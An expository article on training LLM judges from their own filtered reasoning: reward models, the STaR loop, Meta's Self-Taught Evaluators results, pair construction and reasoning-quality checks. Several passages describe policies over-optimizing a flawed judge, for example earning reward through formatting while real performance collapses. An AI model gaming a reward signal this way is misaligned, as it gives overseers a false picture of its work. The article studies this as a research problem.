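# Self-taught judges: language models that learn to evaluate answers from their own synthetic reasoning

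## What is a self-taught judge, and why train one?

A judge is a language model that reads an instruction and one or more answers to it, writes out some reasoning, and ends with a verdict or a score. A self-taught judge learns to do this from its own reasoning about pairs of answers, without a person labeling which answer is better. The label comes from how the pair was made. For example, one answer might respond to the instruction and the other to a slightly different instruction, so the second should be a worse answer to the original.

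*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of the task. A user types "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". Answer A gives 35% and shows the working, which is to divide the gap of 4,200 by 12,000 and multiply by 100. Answer B is nearly identical and also gives 35%, but it opens with "percentage increase" and labels its formula "percentage calculation", where A uses "percentage difference" both times. The judge first checks both answers for errors and finds none. It then scores them on five criteria (accuracy, relevance, clarity, use of the formula, and grasp of the context). Both get full marks on the first four. On context, the judge gives A 4 out of 5 and B 3, calling "percentage calculation" less precise. Its output ends with the verdict, the letter A.

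That verdict is debatable, because the formula in both answers computes an increase over a starting value, and B's opening words fit it at least as well as A's. The layout is typical, though. The reasons come first, followed by a single letter that a program can extract. Together, the reasons and the letter make up a judgment trace.

### Grading models and training them

Developers use judges to replace human graders and to train other models. People ask chatbots for things like a travel blog post about Hawaii, which has no reference answer. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that neither hand-written rules nor software that measures overlap with a reference answer can grade such a post. People can grade it, but they are slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues therefore had GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship model, compare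 answers to 80 questions, and checked its verdicts against those of 58 people, mostly graduate students.

On the first turn of each dialogue, GPT-4 agreed with a human grader 85% of the time, while two human graders agreed with each other 81% of the time. Those figures exclude ties and pairs on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. When ties are included and those changed verdicts are counted as ties, agreement drops to 66% between GPT-4 and a human and 63% between two humans. On these questions, GPT-4 matched a human grader's verdicts about as well as a second human did, but the human graders were not very consistent with each other.

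In training, the judge's verdicts steer another model, called the policy. The policy writes answers, the judge compares or scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-rated ones more likely. Any model whose scores or verdicts are used this way is a reward model, and in self-rewarding set-ups a single model acts as both judge and policy. Errors do more harm here than in grading, where a bad verdict misplaces one model on a leaderboard. In training, the policy learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly rates highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the reward at best a proxy for the real objective and warns that a policy can over-optimize it.

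### How a reward model learns from human comparisons

The usual reward model writes no reasoning at all. It is a language model with one small extra layer, which turns the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number, and for that reason it goes by the name of scalar reward model. Its training data come from annotators. An annotator sees a prompt x and two answers, and marks one as preferred (y⁺) and the other as rejected (y⁻). The model's scores r then imply a probability that the preferred answer wins, under a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

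P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability. If the model scores the preferred answer two points above the rejected one, the implied probability is 88% and the penalty is about 0.13. If it scores the preferred answer two points below, the probability is 12% and the penalty is about 2.13, so the update raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward.

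Only the differences between scores for the same prompt matter. Adding ten points to every answer to one prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. The data also determine these differences only for the kinds of answers annotators compared. For other answers, *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that many different scoring functions fit the same data equally well.

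The labels can also be unreliable. Two reasonable annotators may disagree, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A reward model that fits such labels perfectly will also learn the mistake.

### What human comparisons cost, and how they go stale

According to Lambert, a smaller contract for this data, at around $500,000, might deliver weekly batches over six weeks. The first weeks go largely to calibration, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of those early batches. Buyers have to book specialist work, such as mathematics or coding, weeks ahead. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of this data probably never reaches a final model. For the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches.

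Preference data also goes out of date. Annotators compare answers written by the models available at the time. Once training has improved the policy, it writes different answers, and the old pairs give little information about the distinctions that now matter. Replacing them can also get harder. As Meta's Llama 2 chat models improved, the share of pairs that annotators rated as negligibly different or could not decide on rose sharply, because they were now choosing between two good answers.

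Meta kept buying preference annotations for its next generation of models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company ran six rounds of post-training and collected new annotations in each. It used only the latest batches when it trained the policy directly on preferences, but it trained the reward model on everything gathered so far, so old comparisons evidently still had some use.

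*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of repeatedly retraining chat models in production, gives figures for this decay. Reward models predicted human preferences in later, unseen batches of ordinary chat data with about 55–60% accuracy, where chance is 50%. One of these models reached 74.2% on a batch whose data had been used to train it. Part of that gap may reflect this training, and changes in prompts or annotators could explain more of it, so the whole gap can't be attributed to better policies. Still, a reward model with 55–60% accuracy provides a weak training signal, and a team relying on one has to keep paying for labels.

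A cheaper option is to ask a strong existing model to do the judging. Lambert argues that most teams don't need to train their own judge unless their work depends on private information, because the leading labs already train their models extensively for this task. That seems right for a team that can rent such a model and is content with its biases. But it leaves open how the labs themselves should train a judge, and whether they can do it without buying another million comparisons.

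### Reasoning, voting and the order of the answers

Language models produce text from left to right, so reasoning can only affect a verdict if it comes first. Judge prompts therefore usually ask for an explanation before the verdict. Zheng and colleagues measured how much the kind of reasoning matters by having GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten math questions, with each pair shown in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, which asks for a short explanation, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 judgments. That number fell to 6 when the prompt told GPT-4 to solve the problem itself before comparing the answers, and to 3 when GPT-4 solved the problem separately and was then given its solution as a reference.

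Ten questions is a tiny sample, but one of the printed cases shows what goes wrong. A customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. One answer gives the total as $115, the other as $295. GPT-4, acting as judge, correctly worked out the subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and declared the second answer right. It got the correct total, $280, when asked the same question without seeing either answer, so the answers it was judging had led it into the error.

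Majority voting deals with a different sort of error, mistakes that vary from one trace to the next. Most models choose their words partly at random, so a judge can produce several different traces for the same pair, and the final verdict is the verdict they reach most often. With 32 samples per pair, Wang and colleagues raised accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known labels, from 88.3% to 88.7%. Voting doesn't help when nearly every trace contains the same mistake.

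Position bias is the tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two answers about business etiquette in Japan, in both orders. Each time, it preferred the answer that came first and said that answer was more detailed. To measure the effect, they built pairs of very similar answers by running GPT-3.5 twice on each question. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46%, and Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, for 24%. This is a hard test, since even people sometimes cannot tell such similar answers apart.

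The standard remedy is to run the judge twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a comparison of ways to reduce bias in judges, still lists swapping as the most common method. Wang and colleagues also use a stricter score called position-consistent accuracy, which is the share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders.

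### Three ways to train on judgments

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example outputs, token by token. For a judge, the examples are judgment traces that ended in the right verdict, so the model isn't shown any wrong traces to learn to avoid.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses both. Each training item pairs a chosen output with a rejected one. The update makes the chosen output more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. The loss has the same form as the reward-model loss above, but it replaces the score with the change in an output's log-probability, so DPO needs no separate reward model.

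Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. The model produces a group of outputs for one input, each output gets a reward, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Suppose a judge writes eight traces about one pair, and each trace gets a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. If three are right, the average is 0.375. The update strengthens the three right traces, which are 0.625 above the average, and weakens the five wrong ones, which are 0.375 below it. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every trace matches the average and the model learns nothing from that pair.

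### The Self-Taught Reasoner, and the missing answer key

The idea of training a model on its own correct reasoning predates this work on judges. In *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with a model with 6 billion parameters and about 9,700 multiple-choice questions on common sense, each with a known answer. They gave the model ten worked examples, had it write reasoning and an answer for every question, and kept only the reasoning that led to the correct answer. For the questions it failed, they revealed the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led there, and kept the successful attempts with the hint removed. They fine-tuned the model on all the reasoning they had kept, then repeated the cycle with the improved model writing the reasoning. Each round of fine-tuning started again from the original model to avoid overfitting. The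 final model answered 72.5% of the benchmark's development set correctly, about 1,200 questions separate from the training questions. The original model scored 60.0% when fine-tuned on the answers alone, and a model thirty times larger scored 73.0% with the same kind of training. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) stresses that the method requires questions and their answers but no dataset of good reasoning.

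In principle, the recipe carries over to judging fairly easily. The question becomes an instruction with two candidate answers, the reply is the letter A or B, and the filter keeps the traces that end in the right letter. One difficulty is that a guess between two options is right half the time, compared with a fifth of the time for five options, and the filter keeps every lucky trace along with the sound ones. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method and leave open how to filter out bad reasoning when the decision is binary.

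The bigger difficulty is knowing which letter is right. Anyone can check the answers to the bookshop question by adding up the prices, but the Hawaii blog post, like most of what people ask of a chatbot, has no answer key to check a verdict against. A human preference label could serve as the key, but such labels are expensive and go out of date, which is why a self-taught judge was attractive. Wang and colleagues instead made the pairs of answers themselves, so they knew in advance which answer should win.

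## How does a model learn to judge from its own reasoning?

Wang and colleagues at Meta published their procedure in August 2024. It starts with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter chat model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions, and runs the same loop five times. In each round, the current judge writes reasoning about pairs of answers where the better one is already known. A program discards the reasoning that ends in the wrong verdict, and the researchers train a fresh copy of the original model on the rest.

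### The loop in detail

1. Mixtral, a language model from the French company Mistral, sorts instructions that people had typed into ChatGPT (the WildChat collection) into categories. The researchers keep 20,582 that it classes as reasoning, since they expect these to be hard.
2. For each instruction, Mixtral writes a normal answer and an answer to a slightly altered instruction. The normal answer gets the constructed label "better", and chance decides which of the two the judge will see as answer A.
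3. The current judge writes up to 15 traces about each pair, though in round one Mixtral does this job. The sampling temperature, which sets how much randomness goes into the choice of words, is 0.7, so the traces differ.
4. A program drops every trace whose verdict contradicts the constructed label and keeps one of the remaining traces at random. If none remain, the pair drops out for that round.
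5. The researchers sample equal numbers of traces that end in "A" and in "B".
6. They fine-tune Llama-3-70B-Instruct on this set, which gives them the judge for the next round.

The fine-tuning loss covers only the trace. For an instruction x, answers y_A and y_B, and a trace made of tokens j₁, j₂ and so on, the loss is

−Σₜ log p(jₜ | x, y_A, y_B, j₁, …, jₜ₋₁)

The model takes the instruction and the answers as input but is not trained to produce them. This seems sensible, since half of the answers are deliberately bad and a judge does not need to learn to write them.

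Step 5 balances the number of A and B verdicts to correct a side effect of the filter. If the judge leans towards A, it will be right more often on pairs where A is the better answer, so the filtered set will contain more A verdicts than B verdicts. Fine-tuning on that set would reinforce the lean. Equal numbers prevent this, but they don't correct other faulty patterns in the traces.

Every round starts again from the seed model, so only the text of the traces carries over from one judge to the next. Training makes at most two passes over the data. The researchers save a copy of the model every 100 steps and pick the best one by its accuracy and position bias on held-out pairs.

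The choice of instructions also affected the judge's score. When Wang and colleagues applied the method to WildChat's coding instructions, the judge scored 79.4 on RewardBench, compared with 83.5 for a similar run on the reasoning instructions.

### Scores by round

The table gives the results in percent. Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning are three of RewardBench's four categories. The MT-Bench column shows agreement with human graders on the 80 questions from Zheng and colleagues. The HelpSteer2 column shows position-consistent accuracy on a set of answers with human ratings.

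| Round | RewardBench | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | MT-Bench | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 75.4 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 | 77.8 | 56.5 |
| 1 | 83.9 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 | 79.0 | 59.4 |
| 2 | 86.0 | 75.4 | 89.5 | 81.7 | 78.7 | 58.8 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 89.7 | 83.9 | 78.9 | 61.1 |
| 4 | 87.7 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 82.2 | 77.5 | 61.9 |
| 5 | 88.3 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 | 78.9 | 60.6 |

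About two-thirds of the overall gain on RewardBench (8.5 of 12.9 points) came in round one, when Mixtral wrote the traces. Rounds two and three added 2.1 and 1.5 points, and the last two added 0.2 and 0.6. Those last two gains are too small to be good evidence of improvement, since the final judge's score varied between 88.3 and 88.9 when Wang and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers five times.

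Most of the later improvement was in Chat Hard. The Reasoning score ended at 81.0, below its level after round one, even though the training instructions were all classed as reasoning. In the remaining category, easy chat, the seed model already scored 97.6, near the ceiling, and the final judge scored slightly lower, at 96.6. The other two benchmarks improved little after round one. Agreement with humans on MT-Bench rose by about a point in that round and never went higher, and HelpSteer2 gained about four points in total, roughly three of them in round one. So one round of filtering clearly helped, but the evidence for continuing to five comes largely from RewardBench.

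### What the loop shares with the Self-Taught Reasoner

The outline comes from STaR: write reasoning, keep what ends in the right answer, fine-tune the original model, repeat. Zelikman and colleagues show why this can work by relating it to reinforcement learning. Let J be the expected number of questions the model gets right, r the reasoning it writes, ŷ its answer and y the correct answer. Then

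J = Σ E[1(ŷ = y)] and ∇J = Σ E[1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(r, ŷ | x)]

where the sums run over the questions x, and 1(ŷ = y) equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second expression gives the direction in which to change the model so that J rises. Wrong answers contribute zero, which is the same as filtering them out, and right answers push the model towards writing that reasoning and that answer again. Fine-tuning on filtered traces is therefore a rough form of reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer. Every right trace gets the same reward, however good or bad its reasoning is.

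Keeping one trace per pair gives hard pairs more influence. In the formula, a pair that the judge gets right in 3 of 15 draws counts a fifth as much as a pair it gets right every time, but under the rule of Wang and colleagues, the two count equally. The extra weight helps if the three correct traces contain some insight and hurts if they were right by luck.

The most obvious difference from STaR is that the model gets no hints. In STaR, hints raised the share of questions the model trained on from 69.7% to 86.7% and its accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. Wang and colleagues instead discard a pair when every verdict is wrong. They expected the training set to grow each round as better judges reached correct verdicts on more pairs.

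Hints are less necessary for a judge, because it has only two verdicts to choose from and up to 15 attempts. They also seem riskier for judging, because a model told that the verdict should be A can usually find something to praise in A, whether or not A is the better answer.

The two methods also sample differently. STaR took one answer per question, with the model choosing its most likely words. Zelikman and colleagues also tried replacing hints with sampling at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, but the resulting models were consistently worse than models trained with neither hints nor extra sampling. The added randomness made the model much more likely to reach a correct answer through incorrect reasoning, and in their addition problems the written working eventually became meaningless. Wang and colleagues sample at 0.7 on a task with fewer possible answers, so the same problem would seem to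 apply to their method. But the STaR experiments used a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, and a 70-billion-parameter chat model writes coherent reasoning much more reliably.

### What the filter removes

The filter checks only one letter, so a judge that guessed at random would get it right half the time. With 15 independent guesses, the judge would fail on a given pair with probability 1/2¹⁵, or 1 in 32,768, and would be expected to lose only about 0.6 of the 20,582 pairs. The program would therefore keep a trace for nearly every pair, even though the reasoning in those traces was worthless.

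A real judge is somewhere between this and perfect understanding. As an illustration, take a judge that understands half of the pairs, always judging those correctly and for good reasons, and guesses on the rest. If u is the share of pairs it understands and g is the chance that guessing gets a trace through the filter, the sound share of the kept traces is

u / (u + (1 − u) · g)

The value of g is 1/2 with one draw per pair and almost 1 with 15 draws. It falls to 1/4 if the judge has to be right once in each order of presentation.

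| Rule | Traces kept | Sound | Lucky | Sound share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 15,400 | 10,300 | 5,100 | 67% |
| Up to 15 draws | 20,600 | 10,300 | 10,300 | 50% |
| One draw in each order, both right | 12,900 | 10,300 | 2,600 | 80% |

In this example the extra draws add about 5,100 traces, and all of them are lucky guesses.

That example is slightly unfair because it assumes the judge understands a pair either completely or not at all. Suppose that on the harder half it reasons soundly in one draw out of five and guesses in the others. Going from one draw to 15 then lowers the share of traces that are sound from 75% to 67%, but raises the number of sound traces from about 12,300 to 13,700. More draws can therefore be worthwhile if the seed model has some understanding of the hard pairs.

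Requiring the right verdict with the two answers in both orders catches more guesses than checking one order. It also catches position bias, because a judge that always picks the first answer will be wrong in one of the orders. It doesn't catch shortcuts that ignore order. If a judge always picks the longer answer, its reasoning trace will pass in both orders whenever the longer answer is better.

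These percentages don't estimate what happened in the Meta experiments, because real draws are not independent. Majority voting over 32 traces added only 0.4 points on RewardBench. If a judge were right 88% of the time on every pair, with independent errors, the vote would be right almost always. So on most pairs the final judge must reach the same verdict nearly every time, whether that verdict is right or wrong.

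This helps the filter by removing pairs that the judge consistently gets wrong. But when the judge is consistently right for a bad reason, all 15 traces will probably contain that reason. The arithmetic doesn't show how common this is, so finding out means examining the traces. The example of training data that Wang and colleagues print is the percentage question described earlier. The judge decided it on one debatable choice of words, and the trace passed the filter because it ended in A.

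### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

In 2026, researchers began to measure systematically how well judges' reasons match people's. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues took pairs of answers from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators explain their preferences, and had GPT-5 break each explanation into separate, concrete points. A judge then lists its five main reasons, and another model matches these one to one with the human points. The score is the share of human points that the judge found.

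One case concerns a request for ads for a product called Tips, with a 100-character limit and the message that playing in advance relieves stress. Answer A never names the product, adds hashtags and exceeds the limit. Answer B names the product and stays within the limit, but leaves out the part about playing in advance. The human expert and two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, all choose B. o3-mini justifies its choice by citing B's "Under 100 Characters" heading, emoji and clearly labelled options. It doesn't count the characters or mention that A leaves out the name. It finds none of the four points used for scoring, while the larger o3 finds three.

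A filter that checks only verdicts would keep both traces. Over the whole benchmark, the two models had similar accuracy, but the share of the annotators' reasons that o3-mini found was almost 50% lower. Even the best models found only about 40% of those reasons. A judge that misses them isn't necessarily wrong, since it can have a good reason that the annotator didn't write down.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures more directly what share of a judge's correct verdicts come with reasoning that misses the point. Google's Gemini 3 Pro extracts the decisive factors from a reference explanation and checks whether the judge's reasoning mentions them. Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, failed this check on 40.0% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 and 20.1% on RewardBench 2. GPT-5, with its reasoning mode on, failed on 11.7% and 3.4%, respectively.

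The reference explanations are a weakness here. Gemini 3 Pro wrote them, using human comments for HelpSteer3 but only the known label for the other benchmarks, so a trace can fail because it disagrees with Gemini. Gemini's own rate of 5.6% on HelpSteer3 is weak evidence for the same reason. Lai and colleagues argue, fairly convincingly, that rigid matching can't be a big problem if strong models from other companies do well. Even if all of GPT-5's 11.7% were false alarms, a similar false-alarm rate would not explain most of Qwen3-14B's 40%.

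Flawed reasoning can matter even when the verdict is right, if the judge is used to train a policy. Lai and colleagues trained copies of the same policy with two judges that were nearly equally accurate on HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B at 74.1% and a specialised judge called RRM-32B at 74.7%. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's performance on other tests improved under Qwen3-14B and collapsed under RRM-32B, whose reasoning had failed the check on 59.0% of its correct verdicts. The obvious explanation is that if a judge prefers good answers because of their formatting, a policy can earn reward with formatting alone. The result fits this explanation, but it is only one comparison, and the two judges also differ in other ways.

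### Does unsound reasoning disappear over the rounds?

There is a decent argument that training a judge on its own filtered reasoning should improve it. Suppose that on every pair of answers, the judge reasons soundly in half its traces, always reaching the right verdict, and guesses in the other half. The filter keeps only traces with correct verdicts, so it keeps all the sound traces and half of the guesses, and 67% of the kept traces are sound. If the next judge reproduces that mixture, the share rises to 80% in the following round and 89% in the one after, because the ratio of sound traces to guesses doubles each time. With five possible answers, the ratio would grow fivefold each round, and 83% of the kept traces would be sound after the first. This is one reason the same method works more easily on multiple-choice questions.

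*RL-STaR* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by proof. In a simplified model of step-by-step reasoning, incorrect steps can get into the training data, but the probability that they do shrinks over successive rounds. The proof assumes that the starting model is already better than random at nearly every step. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) offers some practical support. It reports that, with a related training method, the model sometimes got correct answers for the wrong reasons but still kept improving on most tasks. It attributes this to stronger starting models writing good reasoning more often.

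*Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) used a tool that checks logical deductions as the model writes them. Training on every guided solution with a correct answer raised accuracy from 72% to 80% after one round, but the data still included cases where the model reasoned for a few steps and then guessed. Keeping only solutions whose reasoning the tool had certified let the model keep improving where simpler methods collapsed, but no such tool exists for judgments such as which travel blog post is better.

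The hopeful argument also depends on bad reasoning being no more accurate than a coin flip, but shortcuts can be much more accurate. Suppose the guesses in the example were replaced by a shortcut that picks the right answer 95% of the time. After five rounds, the share of sound traces would have risen only from 50% to about 56%, because the filter can hardly distinguish a good shortcut from understanding.

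Experiments with judges suggest that this is a real problem. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for the right verdict. Its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of right verdicts with faulty reasoning also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. For the 8-billion-parameter version, that share fell only slightly, from 45.8% to 44.6%, so training on verdicts doesn't always make reasoning worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues also saw agreement with human reasons decline under this kind of training. When they rewarded matching reasons as well, agreement rose from 25% to 37%.

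Training on filtered traces can also fail to help. *Generative Reward Models* applied the STaR loop to an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge, with labels from an existing preference dataset. Fine-tuning on the traces with correct verdicts left accuracy on held-out pairs at 67.4%, compared with 67.75% before training. Using DPO, with the incorrect traces as rejected outputs, raised accuracy to 73.9%. Meta's much larger gains could come from the bigger model, the contrasting pairs or the choice of benchmark, and these results don't show which.

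What would it take to filter on reasoning without human explanations to compare it with? Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, break each trace into individual claims and score it on three questions:

- Do the answers support the claims, and do the conclusions follow from them?
- Does the trace cover the differences that matter?
- Do the supported claims add up to the stated verdict?

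A conclusion scores no higher than its weakest premise, and the overall quality Q is the geometric mean of the three scores, so a trace can't make up for a false claim by being thorough. Traces are then ranked by

(O + λQ) / (1 + λ), with 0 < λ < 1

where O is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Since λ is below 1, a right verdict always beats a wrong one, and quality decides between traces with the same verdict. This yields training pairs even when all eight traces sampled for an input are right, a case in which a check on the verdict has nothing to compare.

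Adding about 3,000 of these pairs to training on verdicts raised a Llama-3.1-8B judge's position-consistent accuracy from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench. The training data did not come from either benchmark. Sun and colleagues also edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important point, and checked whether the judge's reasoning changed too. With their method, the share of reasoning traces that repeated a claim the edit had made false fell from 34.0% to 11.1%.

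So traces that reach the right verdict differ in ways that matter for training, and filtering only on verdicts discards that information. But three of the eight traces came from GPT-4o, a stronger model than the 8-billion-parameter judge. If those traces tended to rank highest, some of the improvement may have come from training on a stronger model's reasoning. The scoring also relies on language models, which can make the same mistakes as the judge. And these experiments used human preference labels from HelpSteer3, so they don't show how often the traces behind a self-taught judge are unsound.

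What a self-taught judge learns depends heavily on how the worse answer in each pair was made. If the worse answer responds to a different instruction, the judge might get most pairs right by picking the answer that stays on topic, without checking whether either one is correct. The verdict filter would keep nearly all of the resulting reasoning traces.

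## How can one answer be known to be worse without a human label?

A constructed label is a prediction about which answer in a pair is better, so it may be wrong. The five main ways to make a pair differ in how reliable their labels are.

### Five ways to make a contrasting pair

1. Answer an altered instruction. A user asks how long to boil an egg for a runny yolk. A model changes the question to ask about a firm yolk and answers that well, recommending eleven minutes. The answer is clear and accurate, but it doesn't help this user.
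2. Ask for a bad answer. The model sees the original question with a request to answer it poorly, and writes "boil it until it seems done".
3. Use a gold answer. A train leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 2 hours 35 minutes. A model solves the problem several times, and a program pairs a solution that ends in 12:15, the known arrival time, with one that ends in 12:05.
4. Insert an error. "Boil the egg for six minutes, then cool it in cold water" becomes "boil the egg for sixteen minutes, then cool it in cold water".
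5. Use the majority answer. Nobody has supplied the arrival time, so the model tries the train problem 16 times. Nine attempts end in 12:15, four in 12:05 and three in 11:15. The program pairs a 12:15 solution with one of the others.

Gold answers give the most reliable labels, but they exist only for questions with a checkable result. Majority voting works for similar questions that have no answer key, provided the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. For open-ended requests, the remaining options are altered instructions, deliberately bad answers and inserted errors.

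The training set for *J1* (2025), a later judge trained by reinforcement learning, combines synthetic pairs for 17,000 WildChat prompts and 5,000 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset.

### Altered instructions or deliberately bad answers?

Wang and colleagues show Mixtral the original instruction and the normal answer to it. They prompt the model to write, in one reply, an altered instruction that is "highly relevant but not semantically identical" to the original and an answer to the altered instruction.

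Wang and colleagues also tried asking for a bad answer directly. Training on those pairs gave a RewardBench score of 80.7, compared with 83.8 for altered instructions and 75.4 for the seed model, so deliberately bad answers produced over 60% of the gain that altered instructions did. The three-point difference between the two methods is larger than the variation the team saw when they shuffled the order of the answers, but its exact size is uncertain because each method was trained only once.

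A plausible reason for the difference is that a judge can reject some bad answers without reading the instruction. "Boil it until it seems done" is a bad answer to almost any question, but advice to boil an egg for eleven minutes is bad only because the user wanted a runny yolk. Altered instructions force the judge to compare the answer with the request, at least when the two answers are equally well written.

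Even then, the judge could pick up on a difference in style, because Mixtral is given the first answer before it writes the second. One could remove such cues by using each pair twice, the second time with the altered instruction and the label reversed. Any preference that ignored the instruction would then be wrong half the time. Wang and colleagues' procedure doesn't include this step.

They did compare different sources of pairs, each used to train the same seed model. The table shows RewardBench scores in percent.

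| Source of pairs | Basis of the label | Overall | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed model) | – | 75.4 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Safety prompts (hh_rlhf) | Human preference | 79.6 | 55.4 | 87.0 | 78.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Gold answer | 79.3 | 58.8 | 79.4 | 83.0 |
| Coding prompts (WildChat) | Altered instruction | 79.4 | 55.9 | 85.3 | 79.7 |
| Reasoning prompts (WildChat) | Altered instruction | 83.5 | 70.6 | 84.2 | 81.6 |

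Wang and colleagues conclude that each source mostly helps the categories related to it. Two categories fit this conclusion, since safety pairs gave the highest Safety score and mathematics pairs the highest Reasoning score. But every source, even the unrelated school mathematics, raised the Safety score by at least ten points, so some of that gain must come from general practice at judging.

Chat Hard improved only with the reasoning prompts. The coding pairs were built the same way, but they lowered that score by three points. So the altered instruction alone doesn't explain the strong result in the main experiment, and the choice of prompts matters at least as much. The comparison can't fully separate these two factors, because the safety and mathematics pairs differ from the others in both prompts and labels.

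The trained judge scored 83.9 in the main experiment, which used Mixtral, and 81.4 when Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote both the pairs and the first round of traces itself. When Llama wrote traces about Mixtral's answers, the score was 80.0. A judge can therefore improve using only its own text, but in this case help from another model added about two and a half points.

### A judge that looks at images

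The pairs in the main experiment all came from one method. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) combined two other methods in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* to train a vision-language judge, which sees an image along with the question and answers. They started with Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, an 11-billion-parameter model from Meta, and about 100,000 questions about images. The same model wrote the answers, made some of them worse and judged the results.

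For captions and other long answers, Lin and colleagues had the model introduce errors by changing one or two details, such as a number or the colour of an object, while keeping the length, structure and style the same. They wanted the altered answer to remain plausible so that the judge would have to check it against the image.

The printed example goes well beyond this. A "bustling downtown area" with 40-storey glass skyscrapers becomes a quiet suburb with colonial brick buildings of 10 to 15 storeys, and the afternoon sunlight becomes moonlight. Almost any model that can see the picture should judge that pair correctly.

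The way the answers are paired also has a weakness. The model writes two separate answers, then one is altered and the other is left unchanged. If the unchanged answer already contains three mistakes and the other had none before it was altered, the altered answer may still be the better of the two. Pairing an answer with an altered copy of itself would avoid this, except where the replaced detail was already wrong.

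For questions with multiple-choice, numerical or other short answers, the model answered each one 16 times. If at least five attempts agreed, the most common answer was treated as the better one and a randomly chosen different answer as the worse one. A threshold of three gave similar final accuracy but needed more training data.

The judge then compared each pair in both orders. Lin and colleagues kept only the pairs on which it chose the right answer both times, and fine-tuned the previous round's judge, rather than the seed model, on the traces. The table gives scores, from 0 to 1, on the benchmarks VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench (MMRB).

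| Round | VL-RewardBench | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | MMRB | MMRB Safety | MMRB Visual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.383 | 0.297 | 0.304 | 0.549 | 0.499 | 0.317 | 0.565 |
| 1 | 0.452 | 0.398 | 0.362 | 0.596 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.651 |
| 2 | 0.521 | 0.453 | 0.529 | 0.580 | 0.521 | 0.304 | 0.693 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0.425 | 0.426 | 0.612 | 0.538 | 0.307 | 0.701 |
| 4 | 0.538 | 0.503 | 0.514 | 0.596 | 0.539 | 0.329 | 0.689 |

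The judge's VL-RewardBench score rose from 0.383 to 0.538. Lin and colleagues' abstract gives the final score as 0.51, which matches no row of their results. A score of 0.538 is about the same as those of two 2024 models, Llama-3.2-90B (0.539) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.536), but lower than GPT-4o's (0.624). On MMRB, the judge gained only four points and stayed well behind all three models.

These gains are large, but the seed model started very low. Guessing between two answers should be right about half the time, so a score of 0.383 means the model often preferred the worse answer or failed to give a usable verdict. Some of the improvement may come from learning to produce verdicts in the required format. Progress was also uneven. The hallucination score, which measures whether the judge notices invented image content, fell by ten points in round three and then recovered most of the loss.

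Safety rose only slightly, from 0.317 to 0.329. Lin and colleagues note that they never had the model write toxic or biased answers, so the judge had no such pairs to learn from. In the text experiments above, Safety rose even without safety prompts, so a general improvement in judging evidently doesn't always carry over to safety. Gains on captions also depended on the images, with accuracy rising from 0.54 to 0.64 on one set of everyday requests but falling from 0.58 to 0.52 on another with more varied pictures.

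The share of data that passed the filter grew from 19% at the start to 43% by round four. A judge that guessed at random in both answer orders would pass 25%. The seed model fell below that, probably because it often favoured an answer for its position. The increase shows that later judges agreed with the constructed labels more often and more consistently, but it would also occur if they had learned to recognise altered answers by some quirk of the text.

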